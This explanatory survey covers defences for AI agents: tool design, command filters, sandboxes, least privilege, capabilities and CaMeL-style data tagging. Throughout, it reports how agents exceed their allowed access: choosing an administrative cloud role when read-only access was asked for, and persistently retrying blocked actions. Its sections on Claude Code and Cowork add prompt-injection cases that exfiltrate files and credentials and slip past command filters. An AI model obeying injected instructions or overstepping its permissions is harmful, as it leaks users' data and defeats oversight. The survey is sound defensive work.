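Bechard and colleagues, most of whom work at ServiceNow, measured how much narrow tools can reduce the work agents complete. They gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms. Some agents used catalogues of ready-made tools from popular open-source MCP servers, others used a terminal, and others used a browser. A fourth group had no shell or files, only one tool that could send any request to a platform.

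| Interface | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Ready-made tools, feasible tasks only | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| Browser | 72.2% | 79.9% |
| Terminal | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| One general request tool | 73.5% | 79.2% |

About half of the gap between the ready-made tools and the terminal came from missing tools. On ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks needed a tool the catalogue lacked, such as one for ordering an item. The second row excludes these tasks. Much of the remaining gap came from rigid arguments. For example, a tool for creating an incident report let the agent fill in only a few of the many fields.

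The last row shows that the agents benefited mainly from open access to the platform and hardly at all from the shell itself. The agent in that row was also the cheapest, at $0.15 a task with Sonnet, compared with $0.51 for the ready-made tools, $0.56 for the terminal and $3.29 for the browser.

The comparison is a fair test of tools that companies can download today, but a weaker test of narrow tools in general, since a company could build the missing ones. It also counts every task an agent cannot do as a failure, even though a security team would want an agent to be unable to order equipment if that is not part of its job. Bechard and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results do not show how much harm the extra access would cause when someone manipulates the agent.

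Coding agents show a similar pattern. Schmid, who had argued a few months earlier for separate file tools, removed every tool from an agent except a shell and a viewer for images and other media. On the same set of coding tasks, this version performed at least as well as one with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching, though Schmid gives no figures. In an Anthropic test of finding information on the web, letting Opus 4.6 filter its tool results with code raised accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6%.

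### The cost of long tool lists

A designer who replaces a shell with narrow tools may need dozens of them, and the model normally receives every tool's description before it starts. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of 58 tools from five services, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens, and Anthropic has seen descriptions take up 134,000. Anthropic also reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and supplying incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names.

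One remedy is to have the agent call its tools from code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November 2025, proposes presenting each tool as a file that the agent opens only when needed. In its illustrative example of an agent with a very large tool catalogue, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%. Keeping intermediate results out of the model's context also saves tokens. In Anthropic's measurements, this cut average use on complex research tasks from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or by 37%. Running the agent's code requires a secure environment, which direct tool calls do not need.

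Another remedy is to give the model a search tool for finding the few tools it needs. In Anthropic's tests with large catalogues, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Search shortens the list of tools in the context, but the model can still find and load any tool in the catalogue, and an attacker's instructions could lead it to do so.

Independent evidence that long lists confuse models is mixed. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 short lists drawn from 370 functions. When the right function was on the list, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time from lists averaging 2.2 functions and 87.1% from lists of five. But the shorter lists left out the right function more often, so Claude chose correctly slightly more often overall from the lists of five (73.3% against 71.7%). Some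 choices counted as wrong may have been harmless, because the 370 functions include several that calculate the area of a triangle.

*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply as the number of available tools grew. But the tasks with more tools were also harder for agents that used only the screen, so the tools may not have caused the drop. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) kept the tasks the same and removed tools. Removing two unhelpful services, Mattermost and Plane, raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 8 to 9 out of 25 and left Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 9. Removing the useful one, Grafana/Loki, lowered their scores to 6 and 5, respectively.

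Long tool lists use more tokens, but their effect on accuracy seems modest for recent models with small catalogues. Removing tools that the job does not need saves tokens and improves security. These two goals conflict only when a designer considers replacing many necessary tools with one general-purpose tool.

### Filtering commands

Filters that compare each shell command with a list of allowed or forbidden patterns often fail to block dangerous uses, because they check the command's text and the harm depends on what the command does.

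The same command can be written in many ways. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", and gives the example of a rule meant to limit a download program to GitHub. The rule stops matching if the command puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. An allow rule that misses a harmless command only causes an unnecessary prompt, but a deny rule that misses a harmful command may let it run.

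Approved programs can also do more than their names suggest. Some search programs can delete files, and some programs exist to start other programs. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, permission rules govern the agent's tool calls but not the processes those calls start. Bechard and colleagues found that 97.3% of their terminal agent's calls on ServiceNow used one program, curl, which sends web requests. A filter that allowed curl would have left the whole platform open, but if the filter had banned it, the agent would have written a short script instead.

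Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in 2025. It normally asked the user before running a command, unless the command was on a built-in list of safe ones. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the list was too broad, so an attacker who could get text into the model's context could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.

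Correcting the list was not enough, because a filter also has to interpret each command exactly as the shell will. *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes errors in how Claude Code parsed commands. These errors let an attacker bypass its check for read-only commands and run code, until Anthropic fixed them in version 1.0.93. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* describes another command injection flaw, fixed in version 2.0.55. Claude Code now asks for approval whenever it cannot fully parse a command, and its documentation states that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program.

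Filters still catch accidents, since an agent that writes a destructive command by mistake usually writes it in its ordinary form, but they are less reliable against an overly persistent agent. Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a second model to judge what a command would do. Anthropic reports that this catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox doesn't have to interpret commands because the operating system enforces its limits when a program tries to open a file or a network connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code's sandbox also covers any scripts and programs that a command starts. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and its internet traffic must pass through a proxy, a program that allows or blocks each connection.

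Within those limits, the agent can work without asking for permission. This matters because users had been approving about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the prompts increased. The sandbox reduced prompts by 84%.

A sandbox also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing about the user was suspicious, but a sandbox that blocked the credentials file or the outside address would have prevented the theft.

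A sandbox limits where an agent can act, but it doesn't prevent unwanted actions within those limits. If the working folder holds a temporary file and the only copy of a contract, the agent can delete either one. A sandbox would have saved the Antigravity user's drive, but not the patent application in the STAC example if the agent could write to the folder that held both copies. Anthropic's guide to sandboxing warns that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read.

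That happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). As in the Claude Pirate attack, injected instructions made Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers, which the sandbox allowed it to contact. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though the files got out. The company then added a proxy that checks whose account a request uses by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

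Designers can make a sandbox stricter in other ways. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent write files but not delete them. However, isolation in the virtual machine also kept companies' security software from seeing what the agent did there.

### Are narrow tools safe?

Two narrow tools can still cause harm in combination, as the file search and mail tools did when the assistant leaked the rival's price. Narrowing the tools makes each step easier to check, but it does not determine which steps should follow one another.

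Some tools also have broader effects than their names suggest. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with 83 tools needed data that none of the tools provided, so it used a tool for creating scripts to write one and then ran it on the server. Creating a script is a single operation, but its effects include everything the script can do. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the narrow catalogue only moved the action into a form that was harder to audit.

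A practical design uses both kinds of tool. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, and a sandboxed shell can do much of the rest. The office assistant could compare prices in a shell that has copies of the quotes but no network connection, and email suppliers only through the mail tool. The employee would then have to review the recipient and message of an email instead of a program.

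A narrow tool can also have a broad credential, so that only the tool's code limits what it can do. OWASP describes an agent that recommends products to customers and needs to read only one table of a database. If its lookup function uses an account that can change every table, and the code pastes the model's text straight into a database command, an attacker can use that flaw to reach customer records or alter prices. If the account could read only the products table, the same flaw would expose only the product catalogue.

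## Least privilege for agents and where it stops helping

Limiting the product lookup to one table applies the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because only programs that held a privilege can have misused it.

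Saltzer and Schroeder's companion principle, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. Otherwise a program could bypass its limits through any unchecked route. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the authority behind it may have changed. A developer who tells a coding agent not to ask for permission again accepts that risk.

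### Why agents strain the principle

The office assistant has no fixed job, so its developer cannot list in advance the rights it will need. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can send money, an ability it needs to refund someone but not to summarise an inbox. A policy fixed in advance must either allow payments during every summary or prevent every refund.

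The rights an agent needs can also change during a task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent only needs to find that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent then also needs to read other messages and to post. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The to-do list, which creates a legitimate need for more rights, and the attacker's instruction both reach the agent as text.

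Existing authorisation systems do little to tell them apart. El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual ways of delegating access don't show what the user originally wanted, so an agent can request excessive permissions without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

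Speed also makes least privilege harder to enforce. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* notes that companies often review employees' access quarterly, but large numbers of short-lived agents need a system that enforces limits in real time.

### Four ways to grant rights

The simplest option is a fixed role. The company could give the office assistant its own account, with access to supplier contracts, quotes and the purchasing mailbox. An attacker could not use the assistant to get salary letters. But while answering one supplier, the assistant could still open every other supplier's contract, because other requests might need that access. It might also use the contracts to answer questions from a trainee who is not allowed to see them.

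The company could instead have the assistant use the rights of whoever is asking. OWASP recommends this, with those rights limited to the minimum necessary. The assistant would then show the trainee only what the trainee can already open. But the purchasing employee's account can open salary letters and performance reviews, so unless the company narrows that access, an attacker's email could get the assistant to open them.

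If rights were granted per task, an assistant asked for a contract's renewal date could read only that supplier's messages, contract and price list, and write only to that supplier. Instructions hidden in the price list could no longer make the assistant open other files or email a stranger, but they could still make it give the wrong date or agree to new terms in its reply. If the task is to compare two quotes, the assistant also needs to read the rival supplier's price.

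Credentials that expire after use can be added to any of these. In an example policy from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. Someone who finds that credential in a log an hour later cannot use it. But expiry does not distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call made within the same 30 seconds. It also does not remove information from the model's context, so once the assistant has read the rival's quote, it still has the price even if the company revokes its access to the file.

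### Do per-task rights work?

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated the effect of the credential from the effect of the model. Five small models read content that contained malicious instructions, and each chose its next tool call. The test software then submitted the same call both with a broad credential and with credentials limited to the task. Harmful calls ran in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the limited credentials. The checks denied no permitted call.

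Hagverdiyev set each task's limits by hand and counted a call as harmful only if it fell outside them, so a working check had to score zero. The experiment shows that a credential can restrict a model even after an attacker has fooled it, but not that anyone can write the right limits for thousands of different requests.

Progent uses a language model to write the rules for which tool calls an agent may make. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules such as one that allows a search for Alice's email. Ordinary code then checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

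After a tool returns a result, the model can propose new rules. Because an attacker may have written part of that result, a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares the new policy with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy allows anything the old one did not. In the to-do example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but limiting it to the user's own Slack name does not. If the attacker's email leads the model to propose adding permission to send email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

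Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading data that contains attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules that the model wrote before the agent had read anything.

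The AgentDojo test was lenient because the researchers allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task and left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored those attacks and ran Progent on 949 AgentDojo attack cases, also with GPT-4o. They compared it with their own system, AGENTCAP, and with an undefended agent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
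|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 73.6% | 45.6% |
| Progent | 68.0% | 59.6% | About 5% |
| AGENTCAP | 78.4% | 74.9% | 5.1% |

Progent completed fewer tasks because its rules often allowed only the arguments that the model had predicted. AGENTCAP instead checks whether a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment, is supported by a trusted source. The test favoured AGENTCAP because the researchers wrote its policies by hand with the benchmark's task descriptions available, whereas a company does not know its employees' requests in advance. With the newer GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP cut attack success from 33.2% to zero, but task completion without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt to the defence.

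Attack success also depends on how easily the model is fooled. Tiffany and colleagues removed that factor by assuming that the attacker fully controls the agent, then checking whether the policy would let any version of the attack through. Their system, Sapien, writes a policy for each request, and its rules can refer to earlier calls and their results. Its policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where a list of permitted tools blocked about half as many. Across four models, task completion stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. These results are the strongest evidence here for per-task policies because the blocking rates do not depend on the model resisting attacks.

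Relying on the model to limit itself works much less well under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against 500 attacks each in two agent designs. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent chose its actions step by step, and 79.05% when it planned first.

Training can still reduce unnecessary use of access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a trained model acted safely in all 1,020 runs on kinds of task it had not been trained on, compared with 689 for the untrained model. The researchers chose this model from the most stable of three training runs, and the models from the other two did noticeably worse on a routine test.

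### OWASP's eight controls

OWASP's entry on tool misuse, ASI02, recommends eight controls. Velida quotes them in *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* and applies them to a chatbot for personal health data. The table groups them by main effect, though some have more than one.

| Effect | Control | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts access | Least agency and least privilege | Permissions, a maximum rate and allowed destinations for each tool |
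| Restricts access | Sandboxes and egress controls | Isolated execution, with no connections to unapproved destinations |
| Restricts access | Just-in-time access | Temporary credentials that belong to one session and expire after use |
| Checks a call | Authentication and approval | Authentication of every call, and human confirmation of high-impact ones after a preview |
| Checks a call | "Intent gate" | Software that validates a call's purpose and arguments before it runs |
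| Checks a call | "Semantic firewall" | Exact tool names and versions, and a check of what the call means |
| Limits or records damage | Adaptive budgets | Ceilings on cost, call rate or tokens |
| Limits or records damage | Logging and monitoring | Permanent logs, with alerts for unusual chains of calls |

Velida's chatbot shows how tightly an agent can be restricted when its job is simple. Its 12 tools can only read data, at most a year's worth at a time, from one service. An attacker who manipulated the model could not delete anything. Velida has not built a central intent gate or a cap on calls per conversation, but these omissions matter less for a project with one user and no tools that change data.

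Least privilege is not enough for the purchasing department's assistant. However tightly the company restricts the assistant's access, it still has to write to the supplier that should not learn the rival's price. A budget would not help, because the leak takes only one email, and a log would normally reveal the leak only after the email had been sent.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace prevention. Their example was a tactical plan, which its owners can change once they know someone has seen it. A company can likewise change a leaked password, but it cannot make a supplier forget a price. To prevent this leak, the company has to rely on checks that run before the tool call and assess what the email would reveal.

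### What least agency adds

TechRepublic summarizes least agency as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for "safe, bounded tasks". Unlike least privilege, which limits what the agent can reach, it limits what the agent can do on its own initiative. Two assistants with the same permissions can differ in agency, for example if one sends its emails and the other leaves them as drafts for the employee.

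A company can also limit how long an agent keeps trying after its actions are blocked. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions, and once it has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. This helps against over-persistence because an agent that keeps looking for ways around a refusal will soon reach the limit. Reducing the agent's permissions would not have the same effect if every new attempt used a permission it needed for its work.

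Each reduction in autonomy gives a person more decisions to make, so its value depends on how well people make them.

### How reliably people catch dangerous calls

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, although they may also find more to disagree with in a plan.

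Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure because few testers refused even early in the session.

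The testers risked none of their own files, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either worked that way or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

Auto mode's checking model blocked 89% of the commands the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused. Trajectory Labs separately tested prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance accounted for most of that result.

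The checking model has a different weakness from a tired reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The model also does not see tool results, so attackers cannot use them to send it messages. A similar check on the office assistant could read an email that mentioned the rival's price, but it would not see a warning that the price was confidential if that warning appeared only in the quote.

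People may review requests more carefully if the system interrupts them less often and asks about something that matters. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. When a security-conscious reviewer examined these and the initial policy, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. The purchasing employee could approve a single plan to compare two quotes and ask the more expensive supplier for a better price. But the plan would not show that the email to that supplier would reveal the rival's price, so the employee would have to read the email as well.

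### Harm that remains when every right is necessary

Suppose the company has removed every right that the assistant does not need for its current task. If a harmful sequence of calls uses only the remaining rights, the company cannot block it by removing rights without also preventing the assistant from finishing the task, because the task needs every right that remains.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay "within the least privilege for accomplishing the user task", such as one that persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product to other valid options. For example, a paper supplier could send a quote that misleads the assistant into recommending that supplier. The assistant would still be doing only what the employee asked, which was to read the quotes and report back.

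The company can respond by defining rights more narrowly, for example by replacing a general right to send mail with a right to email one supplier once. The right to issue a refund can be made very narrow, because a transaction record contains the correct recipient and amount, and Sapien can require the payment to match them. An email to a supplier has no such record. A rule that allowed only one correct email would have to contain its text, which would leave the assistant nothing to write.

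Tiffany and colleagues similarly conclude that, in general, no policy allows only appropriate behaviour, since that can depend on questions such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien can ask a language model these questions, but the model can get them wrong. Even against a fully hijacked agent, Sapien left only 5–7% of AgentDojo attacks possible, compared with 15–38% on Toolathlon. Longer tasks generally need more rights, which let an attacker do more, though some of these attacks may have remained possible because the policies were looser than necessary.

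A better objection is that the rights a task needs depend on how the company organises it. The company could split the job into two sessions, as Schneider and colleagues suggest for long jobs. The first would compare the quotes and pass on only the name of the more expensive supplier. The second would write to that supplier with an empty context and no access to the quotes, so it could not reveal the prices in them.

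Dividing the work this way prevents the leak and still completes the task, so the assistant needs the quotes and the mail tool together only if one session does everything. The email is weaker, though, because the assistant can no longer mention that a competitor is 8% cheaper. If the employee wants that figure included, the second session must receive it. The more expensive supplier could then work out its rival's price from its own, even though the assistant used only the rights it needed.

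## Ambient authority and capabilities

Removing an agent's unneeded rights does not control how it uses the rights it keeps. In most systems, a request names a resource but not the right that allows the request. For example, when a program asks the operating system to delete report.txt, the system checks which user the program runs as and deletes the file if that user is allowed to. The program has ambient authority, meaning that everything it does carries the access rights of the user it runs as.

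To delete report.txt, a second program must present a capability rather than a file name. This capability is a reference that both identifies report.txt and grants the right to delete it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, so this program can delete only the files for which it has been given one. If an attacker gets the first program to ask to delete payroll.txt instead, the system deletes that file too, provided the user has the right to delete it. The second program cannot make that request because it has no capability for payroll.txt.

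Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, credit Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn with joining the name of a resource to the right to use it. Their 1966 design for multi-user computers included a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry located an object, such as a segment of memory, and indicated what the computation could do with it. A program referred to an entry by its number in the list.

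### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the standard example used to argue for capabilities, a mishap at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Administrators had let Tymshare's compiler write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

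Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

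With capabilities, the compiler would have held a reference to the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. The user had no right to write to the billing file, so they would have had no such reference to it. Unix systems can already work this way. In lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a separate launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different.

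### One token for every call

Agents usually run with ambient authority. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) lists the common forms: an open Python interpreter, an unconstrained command shell and unrestricted network connections. According to Bouras and colleagues, the program around the model in a coding agent has the user's privileges, and the model chooses the names of the files and commands those privileges apply to.

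The office assistant likewise holds one token for everything the employee's account can do. An attacker who hides instructions in a supplier's email only has to name targets, such as a file to open and an address to write to, because the token already authorizes access to both. Through the assistant, the attacker can therefore use all of the employee's permissions, including those unrelated to the supplier.

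The assistant is more vulnerable than Hardy's compiler because a model can mistake text in an email for a request from its user, whereas the compiler's code always treated the user's file name as a file name.

### The office assistant with two references

Suppose a supplier asks by email whether a Tuesday delivery would suit, and the employee wants the assistant to accept. A version of the assistant built on capabilities could work as follows:

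1. The employee selects the email thread and asks for a reply. Ordinary code creates two references, one for reading that thread and one for sending a single message to that supplier.
2. The code keeps the references in a table outside the model's context and gives the model only their numbers, 1 and 2.
3. The model calls the read tool with number 1. The code looks up the thread and fetches it with the employee's token, which the model never receives.
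4. The model calls the send tool with number 2 and the text of the reply. The tool has no field for an address.
5. The code sends the message and deletes both references.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the salary file to a stranger, the model may try to obey. But neither the file nor the stranger has a number in the table, and a call with the number 3 finds nothing there. A per-task permission policy could block the same theft by checking names against a rule, whereas here the model cannot submit a name.

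The attacker can still influence the text of the reply. The assistant might accept the wrong day, or repeat an internal comment that a colleague added to the thread.

Ma and Schmid (2026) built a system close to this design in *SecureClaw*. When their agent reads an invoice, a gateway stores the document and returns an unguessable reference ID with a short summary of details such as the vendor, amount and due date. To send the invoice, the model proposes a call containing the ID. A policy engine approves that exact request, and a separate executor checks that nothing has changed before retrieving and sending the document. Only the executor can reach the mail service.

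In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o mini, this reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 60.8% of tasks, compared with 70.1% for an undefended agent. On AgentLeak, a benchmark that also counts leaks in messages between agents, the share of cases with any leak fell from 94.0% to 3.2%.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", combines a fixed plan with rules about where data may go. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model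 that has no tools.

The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in that pattern. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to get the address from them. An attacker who can edit the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

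*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) walks through a smaller request, which is to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles this request in five parts.

- **The trusted plan.** The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
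- **The quarantined model.** This model receives the email and has to return a value of the requested type, in this case an email address. The privileged model never reads the result.
- **The interpreter.** Ordinary software runs the program, makes the tool calls and records which values came from which others.
- **The tags.** According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, each value carries a record of its sources and of who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it inherits the email's untrusted source.
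- **The policy check.** Before each tool call, a Python function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies it. A policy might permit an email only to a trusted recipient and otherwise ask the user.

An attacker who wrote the last email can change the address that the quarantined model returns. But the program already exists by then, so the attacker cannot add a step that searches the mailbox or forwards a file. If the program contains a condition, untrusted data can still affect which branch runs.

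CaMeL could also prevent the leak of the rival's price. Suppose the company tags each quote as readable only by its own staff and the supplier that wrote it. If the quarantined model drafts the email from both quotes, the draft inherits both restrictions, and the policy blocks sending it to the more expensive supplier, who may not read the rival's quote. If the model drafts the email from that supplier's own quote alone, the policy allows it.

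Even then, the choice of recipient depends on the rival's price. CaMeL can track this kind of dependence. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), it blocks an email sent inside a condition that reads a secret bank balance. A strict policy would therefore also block the honest email, or ask the employee to approve it. Asking would be reasonable, because a request for a better price suggests to the supplier that someone else is cheaper.

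### CaMeL's results and costs

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published GPT-4o results on AgentDojo with those of other defences. The last row of the table shows the paper's own defence, a model that rewrites tool results to remove suspicious instructions.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
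|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Rewriting tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

The rewriting model seems the better choice on these figures, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues got some attacks past it after adapting them to the defence. CaMeL's protection against added steps does not depend on a model recognising an attack, and a benchmark with fixed attacks does not measure that advantage. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a higher completion rate of 67% for CaMeL but does not name the model.

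Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models, which helps separate the plan's effect from the policies' effect. Of 144 task-attack pairs, 97 required a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's request. The fixed plan generally stops these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed, so only a check on the data could reliably prevent harm. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half as many as without them.

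Many of the lost tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, for example by paying a bill. Garby and colleagues' own agent lets a plan mark a value from such a file as trusted. This agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

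CaMeL also uses more computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured a median of 3,643 input tokens and 585 output tokens per task, compared with 2,004 and 271 without a defence. The averages differed more, at 13,463 input tokens and 1,843 output tokens compared with 3,764 and 303, so a minority of tasks probably account for most of the extra tokens. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner, and a company could run it on its own machines to keep private data away from the planner's provider.

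Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect inconsistent and duplicated rules at companies with hundreds of services. Policies that often ask the user for approval also lead to the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured in Claude Code's users.

CaMeL's tracking has gaps too. It tags a variable when a branch that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the program skips that branch. Garby and colleagues show that a later step can then infer the secret from the unchanged variable. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, so anyone with the server's log can learn the number by counting the fetches. An attacker who can only plant text cannot make the planner write such a program, because the planner never reads that text, but the planner might write one by accident.

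### Tags on data are not classical capabilities

CaMeL uses the word "capability" differently from Dennis and Van Horn. A classical capability gives a program power over a resource, and the program cannot make the request without it. Willison describes CaMeL's capabilities as "effectively tags" on variables. These tags grant no power, so the plan can still name any tool and any address, and the policy checks the tags to determine whether the call is allowed.

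Capabilities and tags each cover something the other misses. A capability to read the rival's quote controls who can open the document, but once the assistant has opened it, the price is ordinary text that it can put in any message it has the right to send. A tag stays with the price as the interpreter passes it from one value to the next. But tags protect data only if a policy checks them at every point where data can leave, while an agent with no reference to the salary file can't read it and so needs no policy about salaries.

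### Extensions in 2026

Bouras and colleagues use "capability" in yet another sense. Their system, CapScope, gives each agent in a group its own table of permitted reads, writes and commands. They point out that this is not an object-capability system, because the model still names files with strings and software checks the names against the table.

CapScope's advantage is that it can give agents on the same job different rights. In the paper's example, one agent runs a project's tests and another repairs the code. The test output contains a planted instruction to replace a signing key. A policy for the whole task has to allow source code changes for the repair, so it would also let the testing agent replace the key. CapScope allows only the repairing agent to change the source code.

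They tested four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 runs each and Qwen3.5-Flash as the model.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
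| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the attacks were ordinary operations inside the project. Much of CapScope's extra time probably came from agents that kept retrying a blocked action, with no person present to stop them.

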